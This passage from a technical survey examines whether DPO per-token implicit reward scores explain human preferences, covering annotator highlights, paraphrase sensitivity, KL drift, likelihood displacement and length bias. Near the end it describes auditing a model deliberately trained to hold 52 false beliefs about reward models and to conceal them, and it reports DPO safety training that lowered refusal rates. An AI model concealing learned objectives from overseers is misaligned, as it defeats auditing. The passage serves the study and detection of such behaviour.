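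The annotators marked 1,303 passages they disliked and only 145 they liked. They agreed moderately about which response was better (a kappa of 0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but their agreement about exact passages was negligible. CH-Wang and colleagues point out that the annotators weren't asked to mark every fault, so marking different passages doesn't mean they held opposing views. One annotator might well accept another's highlights after seeing them.

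CH-Wang and colleagues used the highlights to improve training and did not compare them with token scores. They had a language model rewrite the disliked passages one at a time, then paired each new version with the previous one, treating the new version as preferred. In human evaluations, the model trained on these pairs had an Elo rating of 1634, compared with 1465 for a model trained on ordinary choices between two responses. The highlights therefore seem to contain information that a single choice leaves out, although the method also produced more than four times as many training pairs.

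### Measuring the overlap

To compare token scores with these highlights, one would score each response with a DPO-trained model and the model it started from, then rank its tokens from the lowest score upwards. Let $D$ be the set of tokens in disliked passages and $F$ the set of tokens that the heat map flags, such as the lowest-scoring half. Three measures describe how well the two sets match:

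$$\text{precision} = \frac{|D \cap F|}{|F|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|D \cap F|}{|D|}, \qquad \text{token F1} = \frac{2\,|D \cap F|}{|D| + |F|}.$$

Precision is the share of flagged tokens that people disliked, and recall is the share of disliked tokens that the heat map flagged. Token F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. The F1 in ProcessBench instead combines results for flawed and sound solutions.

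Token F1 can be very misleading when people highlight a lot of text. The annotators highlighted about 415 words per response, in passages of about 80 words each. Suppose an annotator disliked 400 words of a 600-word response. For simplicity, the table counts each word as one token.

| Words flagged | Disliked words among them | Precision | Recall | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 600 | 400 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
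| 300 at random | 200 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| 300 with the lowest scores | 240 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.69 |

The token scores in the last row contain some information about what the annotator disliked, since they do better than flagging the same number of words at random. But flagging the whole response gets a higher F1 without using any such information. A result of 0.69 therefore means little without the result for random flagging of the same number of words.

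Average precision does not require choosing how many tokens to flag. It is calculated by going down the ranking from the lowest score and averaging the precision at each disliked token. If the five tokens of a short text are ranked in the order disliked, neutral, disliked, disliked and neutral, the precision values are 1, 2/3 and 3/4, and the average precision is 0.81. For a long response, a random ranking has an average precision about equal to the share of tokens that people disliked. In the 600-word example this share is 0.67, so an average precision of 0.70 would be only slightly better than chance.

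A baseline of random words is too easy to beat, because people highlight continuous passages. A better baseline moves each highlight to a random place in the same response, keeping its length. This shows how much overlap to expect if the low scores and the highlights each occur in clusters but are unrelated. The comparison should also include rankings by reference surprisal and by a DPO model trained on shuffled labels. If either agreed with people as well as the real scores did, the agreement would not be evidence that the model had learned people's preferences.

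The overlap between two annotators' highlights is a useful upper benchmark for token scores. If two people's highlights overlap by 0.3 on average, token scores that reach 0.3 with each of them agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. The benchmark may be low when annotators barely agree on exact passages. Showing annotators a set of highlighted passages and asking whether they agree with each highlight could raise it, because a fault that an annotator had overlooked would no longer count as a disagreement.

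Highlights that span whole passages cause a further difficulty. Jiang and colleagues looked at wrong phrases in rejected responses during training and found that the model gave the first token a low probability and the following ones much higher probabilities, because the rest of a phrase follows naturally once it has begun. These are probabilities under one model, not token scores, but the scores may be similarly uneven. A heat map might then mark the first word of an 80-word passage strongly and leave the rest almost white. Its recall would be close to zero, even though the word it marked was in the right place. One could instead compare the average score of each disliked passage with that of unhighlighted passages of the same length, or check how often the lowest-scoring token lies inside a highlight.

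Some complaints are about text that is missing. The list of reasons for disliking a passage includes that it lacks depth, feels incomplete or ignores the instructions. A person can attach such a complaint to a nearby sentence, but token scores can only be assigned to words that are present. It would therefore be sensible to report agreement separately for complaints about errors, wordiness and omissions.

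The DPO model would also have to learn from other people's choices, because 277 responses are too few to train one from scratch. A mismatch between its scores and the highlights could then mean the two groups of annotators cared about different things. Limiting the comparison to pairs that the model and the annotator rank the same way would reduce this problem, though two people can prefer the same response for different reasons.

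### How stable the preferences are

Any comparison with people's judgements is limited by how consistent those judgements are. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. In each pair, only one answer drew on stored personal information about them. Ten people returned after three days and judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

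| First judgement | Same response preferred again | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| All pairs | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

The rest were not all reversals, because people could also answer that the two responses were about the same. The difference between strong and slight preferences is as expected, but with so few comparisons it could easily be due to chance. The researchers still considered slight preferences too unreliable for testing their reward model, so they used only the strong ones.

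Leaving aside the "about the same" answers, a 68% match is what we would expect if a person leaned towards one response in every pair and chose it 80% of the time, independently on each occasion. The two choices would then match with probability $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$. Even someone who knew every one of these leanings would predict only 80% of the recorded choices. The person's general preferences would not explain the other 20%, and neither could a heat map.

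Highlights may be less stable than choices, because a person can reject the same response twice and point to different sentences each time. Asking annotators to mark some responses again after a few days would show how consistent their highlights are. DPO learns from thousands of choices, so it is less sensitive to one annotator's mood on one day, and its scores might agree better with the combined highlights of ten people than with any one person's.

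### Why agreement doesn't establish faithfulness

If nearly all the low scores fell on disliked passages, people would find the heat map plausible, but it could still misrepresent what the model's ranking depends on. For instance, we could use potential-based shaping to move reward between a response's tokens until the lowest rewards fell exactly on the disliked words, without changing the ranking. The new map would agree perfectly with the annotator because we had used the annotator's highlights to build it.

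Token scores are computed without anyone's highlights. If the scores matched the highlights much better than reference surprisal did, and better than the scores of a model trained on shuffled labels, then the model must have learned something about which passages people dislike from their choices between whole responses. This agreement still wouldn't show that removing a low-scoring passage would change the ranking, because a token's score leaves out its effect on later tokens.

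Explanations that agree more with people can also be less faithful. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* includes a study, first released in 2024, that compared three forms of explanation for a model's predictions: highlighted single tokens, linked pairs of tokens, and linked pairs of phrases. In one fact-checking example, a claim mentions "the most populous county in the USA" and the evidence mentions "Los Angeles County". A token-level explanation might pick out "USA" and "California", whereas a phrase-level explanation can link the two descriptions of the county.

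Pairs of phrases did best on most of the study's measures, but they showed a trade-off between agreement with human annotations and comprehensiveness, which measures faithfulness by deletion. This is possibly because people mark whole phrases, while a model may depend on only one or two words in each. Highlighting the whole phrase would then bring an explanation closer to the human annotations but use part of the highlight on words the model didn't need.

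The same could happen with token scores. Averaging them over phrases or sentences would probably make a heat map easier to read and closer to an annotator's highlights. If the implicit reward depended mainly on a few scattered words, however, the smoothed map would be a worse guide to which words to delete. Anyone who chose between the two maps by their agreement with people would choose the less faithful one. (The study concerns explanations of a single model's predictions, so whether DPO's scores show this trade-off is a question for a new experiment.)

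Plausible token-level judgements aren't necessarily useful for training either. Jiang and colleagues had a language model rate how much each token improved or harmed the response, then used these ratings to weight the tokens in the DPO loss. Average accuracy was 61.5% on question answering, compared with 61.3% for ordinary DPO, and 48.2% on maths, compared with 48.3%.

The rewritten responses of CH-Wang and colleagues could be used to test agreement and influence on the same text. Each of the 1,303 edits replaces a passage that an annotator disliked and is meant to leave the rest unchanged. One could compute the implicit reward before and after each edit and see whether it rises more when the replaced passage had a low token score. If it didn't, the scores could agree with the annotators and still be a poor guide to what the model's ranking depends on. The edits would also need checking,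 since CH-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some intermediate versions may be worse than the ones they replaced.

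## What moves the scores apart from preference

DPO changes the probabilities of many tokens for reasons that have little to do with preference. The loss allows this because it depends only on each response's total log-ratio. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) describes a similar mismatch in implicit reward models trained on correct and incorrect solutions, where training fits the log-ratio of the whole sequence but users then apply it to unfinished ones. Researchers can measure and remove some of the other influences on a token's score, but a few are hard to distinguish from preference.

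### Surface wording

People usually prefer a response for what it means, but DPO raises and lowers the probabilities of particular tokens, so a paraphrase of a preferred response can lose reward. Razin and colleagues show how this happens by calculating how one gradient step on a preference pair changes the reward of a response outside the pair, holding the network's internal representations fixed.

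For an explicit reward model, the new response's reward changes in proportion to

$$\langle h_{\text{new}},\; h_w - h_l \rangle,$$

where $h_{\text{new}}$, $h_w$ and $h_l$ are the vectors that represent the new, preferred and rejected responses with their prompts. The new response gains reward if its vector aligns better with the preferred response's than with the rejected one's. These vectors largely reflect meaning, so a paraphrase of the preferred response usually gains as well.

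For an implicit reward model, the change is a sum over pairs of tokens, one from the new response and one from a training response. Each pair contributes the similarity of the two tokens' contexts times a coefficient. For a token $a$ in the new response and a token $b$ in the preferred one, the coefficient is

$$\rho = \mathbb{1}[a=b] - \pi(a \mid c_b) - \pi(b \mid c_a) + \sum_v \pi(v \mid c_a)\,\pi(v \mid c_b),$$

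where $c_a$ and $c_b$ are the contexts in which $a$ and $b$ appear. Tokens of the rejected response contribute in the same way with the opposite sign. The coefficient is positive if $a$ and $b$ are the same token. If they differ, it is likely to be negative when each would fit well in the other's place, which is typical of synonyms.

An example with one-word answers shows the effect. Suppose a prompt has only four possible answers, and in the training pair "Sure" is preferred and "No" is rejected. The last column gives the change in each answer's log-probability after a small training step, in arbitrary units.

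| Answer | Probability before | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Sure | 0.5 | +0.6 |
| No | 0.1 | −1.4 |
| Yes | 0.3 | −0.4 |
| Never | 0.1 | −0.4 |

"Yes" means the same as the preferred answer, but it loses exactly as much as "Never".

Theorem 2 of the same paper generalizes the example. It assumes fixed representations, single-token training responses, a small enough learning rate, and a training set that both kinds of reward model can rank perfectly. An implicit reward model then ranks pairs of tokens that never appeared in training with exactly 50% accuracy, however long training lasts, because any two such tokens always gain or lose the same amount. An explicit reward model can rank them correctly if the representations separate good answers from bad ones. The single-token assumption is severe, since a long paraphrase normally shares many tokens with the original. Razin and colleagues also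 note that, under similar conditions, implicit models can generalize well to new prompts if they trained on the responses.

Their experiments drop these assumptions. In the simplest one, each prompt contained a statement and asked whether the model agreed with it. The researchers wrote four responses that expressed agreement, which they treated as preferred, and four that expressed disagreement. They trained each of four small language models as both an explicit and an implicit reward model. Both kinds ranked every pair of original responses correctly, even for new prompts. When the responses were paraphrased, the explicit models' accuracy stayed at 1.0, while the implicit models' accuracy fell to about 0.02.

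On the paraphrases, the implicit models ranked disagreement above agreement almost every time, so they did worse than guessing, which would have scored 0.5. Anyone who coloured the original responses by per-token reward might have concluded that the model rewards agreement, but the paraphrases would have shown that it rewards particular ways of expressing agreement.

The results on ordinary datasets are less extreme, and one favours implicit rewards. The table gives average accuracies for six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. UltraFeedback is a general preference dataset, and RewardMATH consists of maths solutions.

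| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | New pairs from UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | The same pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | New pairs from RewardMATH | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Maths from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | General chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

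After training on general conversation, the implicit models were about ten points better than the explicit ones at maths and code. A model that had learned only the wording of its training pairs would be unlikely to do this. Razin and colleagues leave the reason open. The advantage didn't appear when the models were trained on maths and code and tested on general conversation, where both kinds were close to guessing.

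Razin and colleagues also found that an implicit reward model can learn to judge responses without learning to write good ones, so having to learn both doesn't explain its weaknesses. They trained models to recognize routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. The implicit model judged 99.3% of new pairs correctly but couldn't write a single correct route. The gap between implicit and explicit models also remained when they removed the reference model from the reward, and when they trained explicit models on the representations of every token instead of only the last.

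*RMGAP* (2026) is a benchmark of how well reward models handle diverse preferences. The implicit reward of an 8-billion-parameter DPO model averaged 55.4% on it, while two explicit reward models of similar size averaged 61.9% and 70.0%. The models had different training data, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of using an implicit reward rather than an explicit one.

Paraphrasing can control for wording. One can rewrite a response several times, find the phrase that makes the same point in each version, and average that phrase's total score across versions. If "of course" scores +0.2 and "certainly" scores −0.1 in the same place, the score on "of course" is weak evidence about whether the model rewards politeness.

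### Why good text can score below zero

Even a word that training never singled out will usually have a score different from zero, because probabilities have to add up to one. On average over the reference model's choices, as mentioned earlier, this drift is downwards. Rafailov and colleagues derive the result in one line:

$$\sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,\beta\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)} = -\beta\sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi(a)} = -\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi).$$

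Suppose the reference model gives each of four equally good words a probability of 0.25, and training raises one of them to 0.40 and lowers the others to 0.20 each. With $\beta = 1$, the first word scores +0.47 and the other three score −0.22. The average is −0.05, and three of the four good words would appear in red.

Averaging over the trained model's choices instead gives $+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which is never negative. In the example, the average is +0.05 before multiplying by $\beta$, because the trained model picks the favoured word more often. If every position in a 200-token response matched the example and $\beta$ were 0.1, the typical implicit reward for the whole response would be about −1.0 if the reference model wrote it and +1.1 if the trained model did. So the overall colour of a heat map depends partly on which model wrote the text.

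This explains why preferred responses often become less probable during DPO training, which had puzzled users. Developers commonly fine-tune a model on the preferred responses first and use the result as the reference model. The preferred responses then resemble that model's outputs, so their average implicit reward has to fall below zero as the trained model diverges from the reference model. When Rafailov and colleagues trained a model on Reddit summaries in this way, the implicit rewards of preferred and rejected summaries both declined while the margin between them grew. Without the initial fine-tuning, the average reward showed little trend and the rewards of preferred summaries stayed above zero.

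The drift also varies with position. *Shallow Preference Signals* (2025) reports that the KL divergence between a DPO model and its reference model is high for the first tokens of a response and then falls considerably. The paper concludes that preference data carry most of their signal near the beginning. Another possibility is that the opening settles the style and content of a response, after which the two models continue in much the same way. In either case, early words will tend to have larger scores than late ones. (The weights in TIS-DPO rise towards the end of long responses instead, but they compare two models that trained in opposite directions.)

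A simple correction is to add $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, computed at each token's position, to that token's score. Both models already output the probabilities this requires. A score of zero then means that the token is as favoured as the reference model's average choice at that position. In the four-word example, the scores become +0.52 and −0.17. The corrected scores no longer add up to the margin, because the two responses in a pair receive different corrections.

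### Preferred words that lose probability

The identity explains an average decline, but a preferred word can lose nearly all its probability. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term *likelihood displacement* for cases where the preferred responses become less probable even though the loss decreases. They call it benign if the probability moves to equally good responses, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

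"Unintentional Unalignment" (Razin et al., 2024) describes models trained with DPO on a single prompt with one-word answers. When OLMo-1B learned to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average, a log-ratio of about −4.4, while the probability of "Yes" rose sharply. A heat map of these log-ratios would show the preferred answer in deep red and "Yes" in the same position in green, even though the annotator's choice gave no sign of a preference for "Yes".

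When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but much of the lost probability went to variants such as lowercase "yes". This displacement was benign, but the score of "Yes" would still be about −3.5β.

A language model chooses a word by comparing its internal representation of the text so far with an output vector for each word. Words whose vectors align better with the representation get higher logits. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the representation in the direction of the output vector for "No" minus the one for "Never". In this invented example, the first coordinate of each vector stands for agreement and the second for plainness.

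| Word | Output vector | Probability before | Change in logit | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (−1, 1) | 0.6 | +0.5 | −0.175 |
| Never | (−1.5, 0) | 0.1 | −0.75 | −1.425 |
| Yes | (1, 1) | 0.3 | +1.5 | +0.825 |

"Never" expresses stronger disagreement than "No", so subtracting "Never" from "No" gives a vector, (0.5, 1), that points slightly towards agreement. "Yes" is both plain and agreeing, so it gains the most probability. The margin of "No" over "Never" grows, as the loss requires, but "No" still becomes less probable.

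For longer responses, Razin and colleagues sum each response's internal representations over its tokens, measure the similarity of the two sums, and subtract the squared length of the preferred response's sum. High values of this measure, the CHES score, identified the training pairs that contributed most to displacement, while other similarity measures, including ones based on shared tokens, did not. *DPO-Shift* (2025) also connects displacement with pairs of similar meaning, and finds displacement on test data as well as training data.

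DPO training meant to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe requests instead lowered its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs with high CHES scores largely prevented the drop. In the model trained on all pairs, the words of a preferred refusal could easily have negative per-token scores, while the words of a harmful answer had positive ones. These scores would correctly describe the new model's behaviour but would be badly wrong as an explanation of why people preferred the refusals.

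One safeguard is to list the words that gained most at the same position, after combining variants that differ only in capitalization or spacing, since a red "No" is harmless if "no" is green. If "Yes" is green instead, the red "No" points to displacement. Retraining without the high-CHES pairs would then show whether the score of "No" recovers.

### Endings and length

A response ends when the model outputs an end-of-sequence token, which readers don't see. In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) trained models based on Mistral 7B with several values of $\beta$ and averaged the log-ratio for each token over a validation set. Most tokens had become less probable. Among tokens that appeared at least 100 times, the end-of-sequence token had the largest drop, and the drop was larger for smaller values of $\beta$.

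Some average log-ratios were extreme. A value of −10 means that a token has become about 22,000 times less probable ($e^{10}$). Its score is −1 for $\beta = 0.1$ but only −0.1 for $\beta = 0.01$. If such a token is not a visible word, a heat map that shows only visible words omits one of the largest terms in the sum.

The models' outputs also became longer after DPO. With $\beta = 0.01$, the best setting for this model, the average output was about 75% longer than before. Liu, Liu and Cohan conclude that the models had learned a preference for length.

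Suppose annotators prefer longer responses, so a response earns a reward of 1 if it has a second sentence and 0 if it doesn't. Let $\beta = 1$, and let the reference model stop after the first sentence half the time and otherwise continue with "Additionally". In the optimal model, stopping after the first sentence scores −0.62, "Additionally" scores +0.38, and every later word scores zero. A heat map would therefore show the preference for length on the few tokens that decide whether the response continues, rather than across all the extra words, and a reader could easily conclude that people like the word "Additionally".

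Line breaks often mark such decisions, which may be one reason they scored highly in both maths solutions that Chen and colleagues coloured. A preference for lists or headings would also raise the scores of line breaks, since one usually comes before each new item. Removing the layout from both responses and scoring them again would separate these effects from those of the content, provided the comparison also accounts for how unusual the plain version is for each model.

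Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, studied length in two datasets of human preferences. In a set of conversations, preferred responses averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. In a set of Reddit summaries, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2. From these small differences, DPO produced models that wrote answers twice as long on average. The implicit reward had little or no correlation with length for the dataset responses, but length explained 30 to 46% of its variation for the models' own answers.

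Park and colleagues interpret this as a length bias that appears when the implicit reward is applied to unfamiliar text. The drift described above may be part of the reason. The average score per token is positive on the trained model's own writing, so longer answers tend to have higher totals even if the model has no preference for length. The average is negative on text that resembles the reference model's writing, which could hide a real preference for length. The doubling in answer length is better evidence of a learned bias because it doesn't depend on how the scores are interpreted.

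Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* that length also affects training because token scores are summed. If a preferred response has 300 tokens with an average score of 0.001 and a rejected one has 100 tokens with an average of 0.002, the totals are 0.3 and 0.2. The longer response has the higher total even though its average score is half as large. Lu and colleagues consider dividing each total by the number of tokens, but this also smooths out the differences between tokens. They prefer to sample the same number of tokens at random from each response and sum only those scores.

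Park and colleagues control for length differently, by adding $\alpha$ times the difference in length between the preferred and rejected responses to the margin inside the DPO loss. Length can then account for part of each choice, which leaves less for the log-ratios to account for. In one run on conversations, ordinary DPO nearly doubled the length of answers within the first tenth of a pass through the data, while the modified version hardly changed it and ended with a higher win rate.

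To check how much length affects a heat map of token scores, one could train one model with ordinary DPO and another with a length term added, using the same pairs, and compare the scores. If "Additionally" scores +0.3 under ordinary DPO and +0.05 with the length term, most of its score was due to length. This comparison works only for features someone has thought to measure.

### Artifacts and learned biases

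A low score on the end-of-sequence token could be an artifact of training, or it could accurately reflect a model that ranks longer responses higher. If the model does rank by length, a heat map that shows this is faithful.

The tests from earlier sections can distinguish these cases. The table applies them to length.

| Result | What the score reflects |
|---|---|
| The score is about the same with reversed or shuffled labels | A side effect of training that the preferences didn't cause |
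| The score depends on the labels, but padding a response doesn't raise its implicit reward | Something that the labels taught, though not a general reward for length |
| Padding a response does raise its implicit reward | A learned bias, which the heat map reports correctly |
| Padding also makes people more likely to choose the response | A preference that the annotators shared |

Liu, Liu and Cohan provide some evidence that the end-of-sequence token's score is more than an artifact. They compared the token's log-probability at the end of preferred and rejected responses, and found that DPO separated the two more clearly than a similar method without a reference model did. The other method made the token's probability more extreme overall and produced much longer outputs. DPO models therefore seem to have learned something about where a response should end, in addition to a general reluctance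 to stop. Training with shuffled labels would show how much of that reluctance comes from the preferences.

Preference data alone can't always show whether a feature is a legitimate reason for a preference. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that a spurious feature can be indistinguishable from a relevant one. If the longer answer always contains more facts, for example, the comparisons can't show whether length or content matters, and collecting more pairs of the same kind won't help. Annotators would need to see pairs in which length and content vary separately.

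Removing one bias can also strengthen another. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with reinforcement learning against an explicit reward model and added a penalty for length. The responses became shorter, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels. The reward model favored both length and confidence, and when length was penalized, training relied more on confidence to increase the reward.

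This experiment didn't use DPO, but the same thing could happen to token scores. A model trained with Park and colleagues' length term might have a more sensible-looking heat map, with less colour on line breaks and "Additionally", and more on "clearly" and "definitely". Lamparth and colleagues prove that no evaluation on a fixed set of responses can reliably distinguish removing a bias from replacing it with another. They recommend also examining what the new model writes and tracking several features at once. They surveyed 30 published methods and found none with enough reported evidence to show that it had removed a bias.

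### Pooling scores over many texts

The evidence so far suggests that a single coloured word is hard to interpret. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that the same kind of comparison can still be informative. It compares a fine-tuned model with the original on ordinary web text unrelated to the fine-tuning. At each position, it finds the 100 tokens whose logits have risen most, whether or not those tokens occur in the text. It then counts how often each token makes the list across about 30,000 positions, typically the first 30 tokens of 1,000 documents.

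The method is closely related to the token score. A model's log-probability for a token is its logit minus a number that is the same for every token at that position. The change in logit is therefore

$$\Delta\ell(a) = \log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)} + \text{a constant for the position},$$

and ranking the possible next tokens by change in logit is the same as ranking them by token score. General drift at a position shifts every candidate equally and doesn't affect the ranking.

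The hardest test used a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.3 70B that had learned 52 false claims about what reward models rate highly and had then been trained to conceal them. One claim was that reward models give recipes higher ratings if they contain chocolate, even when it is inappropriate. The most frequently boosted tokens included "chocolate", "Kotlin", "aluminum" and "decimal", which all relate to claims on the list. Kocher and colleagues found tokens related to at least a third of the 52 claims. On Spanish or multilingual text, the boosted tokens included colour words, which matched a claim about Spanish responses. On maths problems, they included "odds", which matched a claim about probabilities.

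"Chocolate" was among the 100 most boosted tokens at 12.5% of positions. With a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, chance would put a token there less than 0.1% of the time, so the pooled result is very strong. But someone who examined only one position would probably have missed it, because "chocolate" didn't make the list at seven positions out of eight.

Pooling across contexts helps because accidental influences vary and tend to cancel out, while a consistent change remains. Suppose training raises a word's log-ratio by 0.1 everywhere, and other influences add random variation with a standard deviation of 1. The change is too small to detect in one context, but averaging over 1,000 independent contexts reduces the standard deviation to about 0.03, which makes the change easy to detect. Pooling would also reduce the noise that Zhao and colleagues found where the reference model is uncertain.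 Consistent with this, Kocher and colleagues found that Diff Mining worked less well with too few contexts.

But pooling can't remove a consistent influence. The finding about the end-of-sequence token came from pooled log-ratios, and more data would have made it clearer. Diff Mining also picked up features of the training material that nobody intended to teach. For a model that had learned false facts about baking and programming, one group of boosted tokens consisted almost entirely of fragments in capitals, because the training documents had headings in capitals. The list for the model with 52 claims also contained "for", "in" and several digits. Matching tokens to claims after the fact is also a somewhat lenient test, since "math" or "Tech" would fit many claims, although "Kotlin" is harder to explain as a coincidence.

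These models learned deliberately planted facts, habits or personas, while ordinary preference data teach many weaker tendencies at once. An obvious test for DPO would be to run Diff Mining on a model trained with the recorded labels and on several trained with shuffled labels, then keep only the tokens that the recorded labels boosted more. A preference for or against apologies might show up clearly in that list even if no single "sorry" had a reliable score.

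The list would describe what training taught the model in general, but it wouldn't explain a particular choice, because a model can favour chocolate and still prefer one chocolate cake recipe to another for its clearer instructions. Pooled scores could help identify chocolate as a feature worth testing, and replacing it with vanilla in one recipe would show whether it affected the margin between the two.
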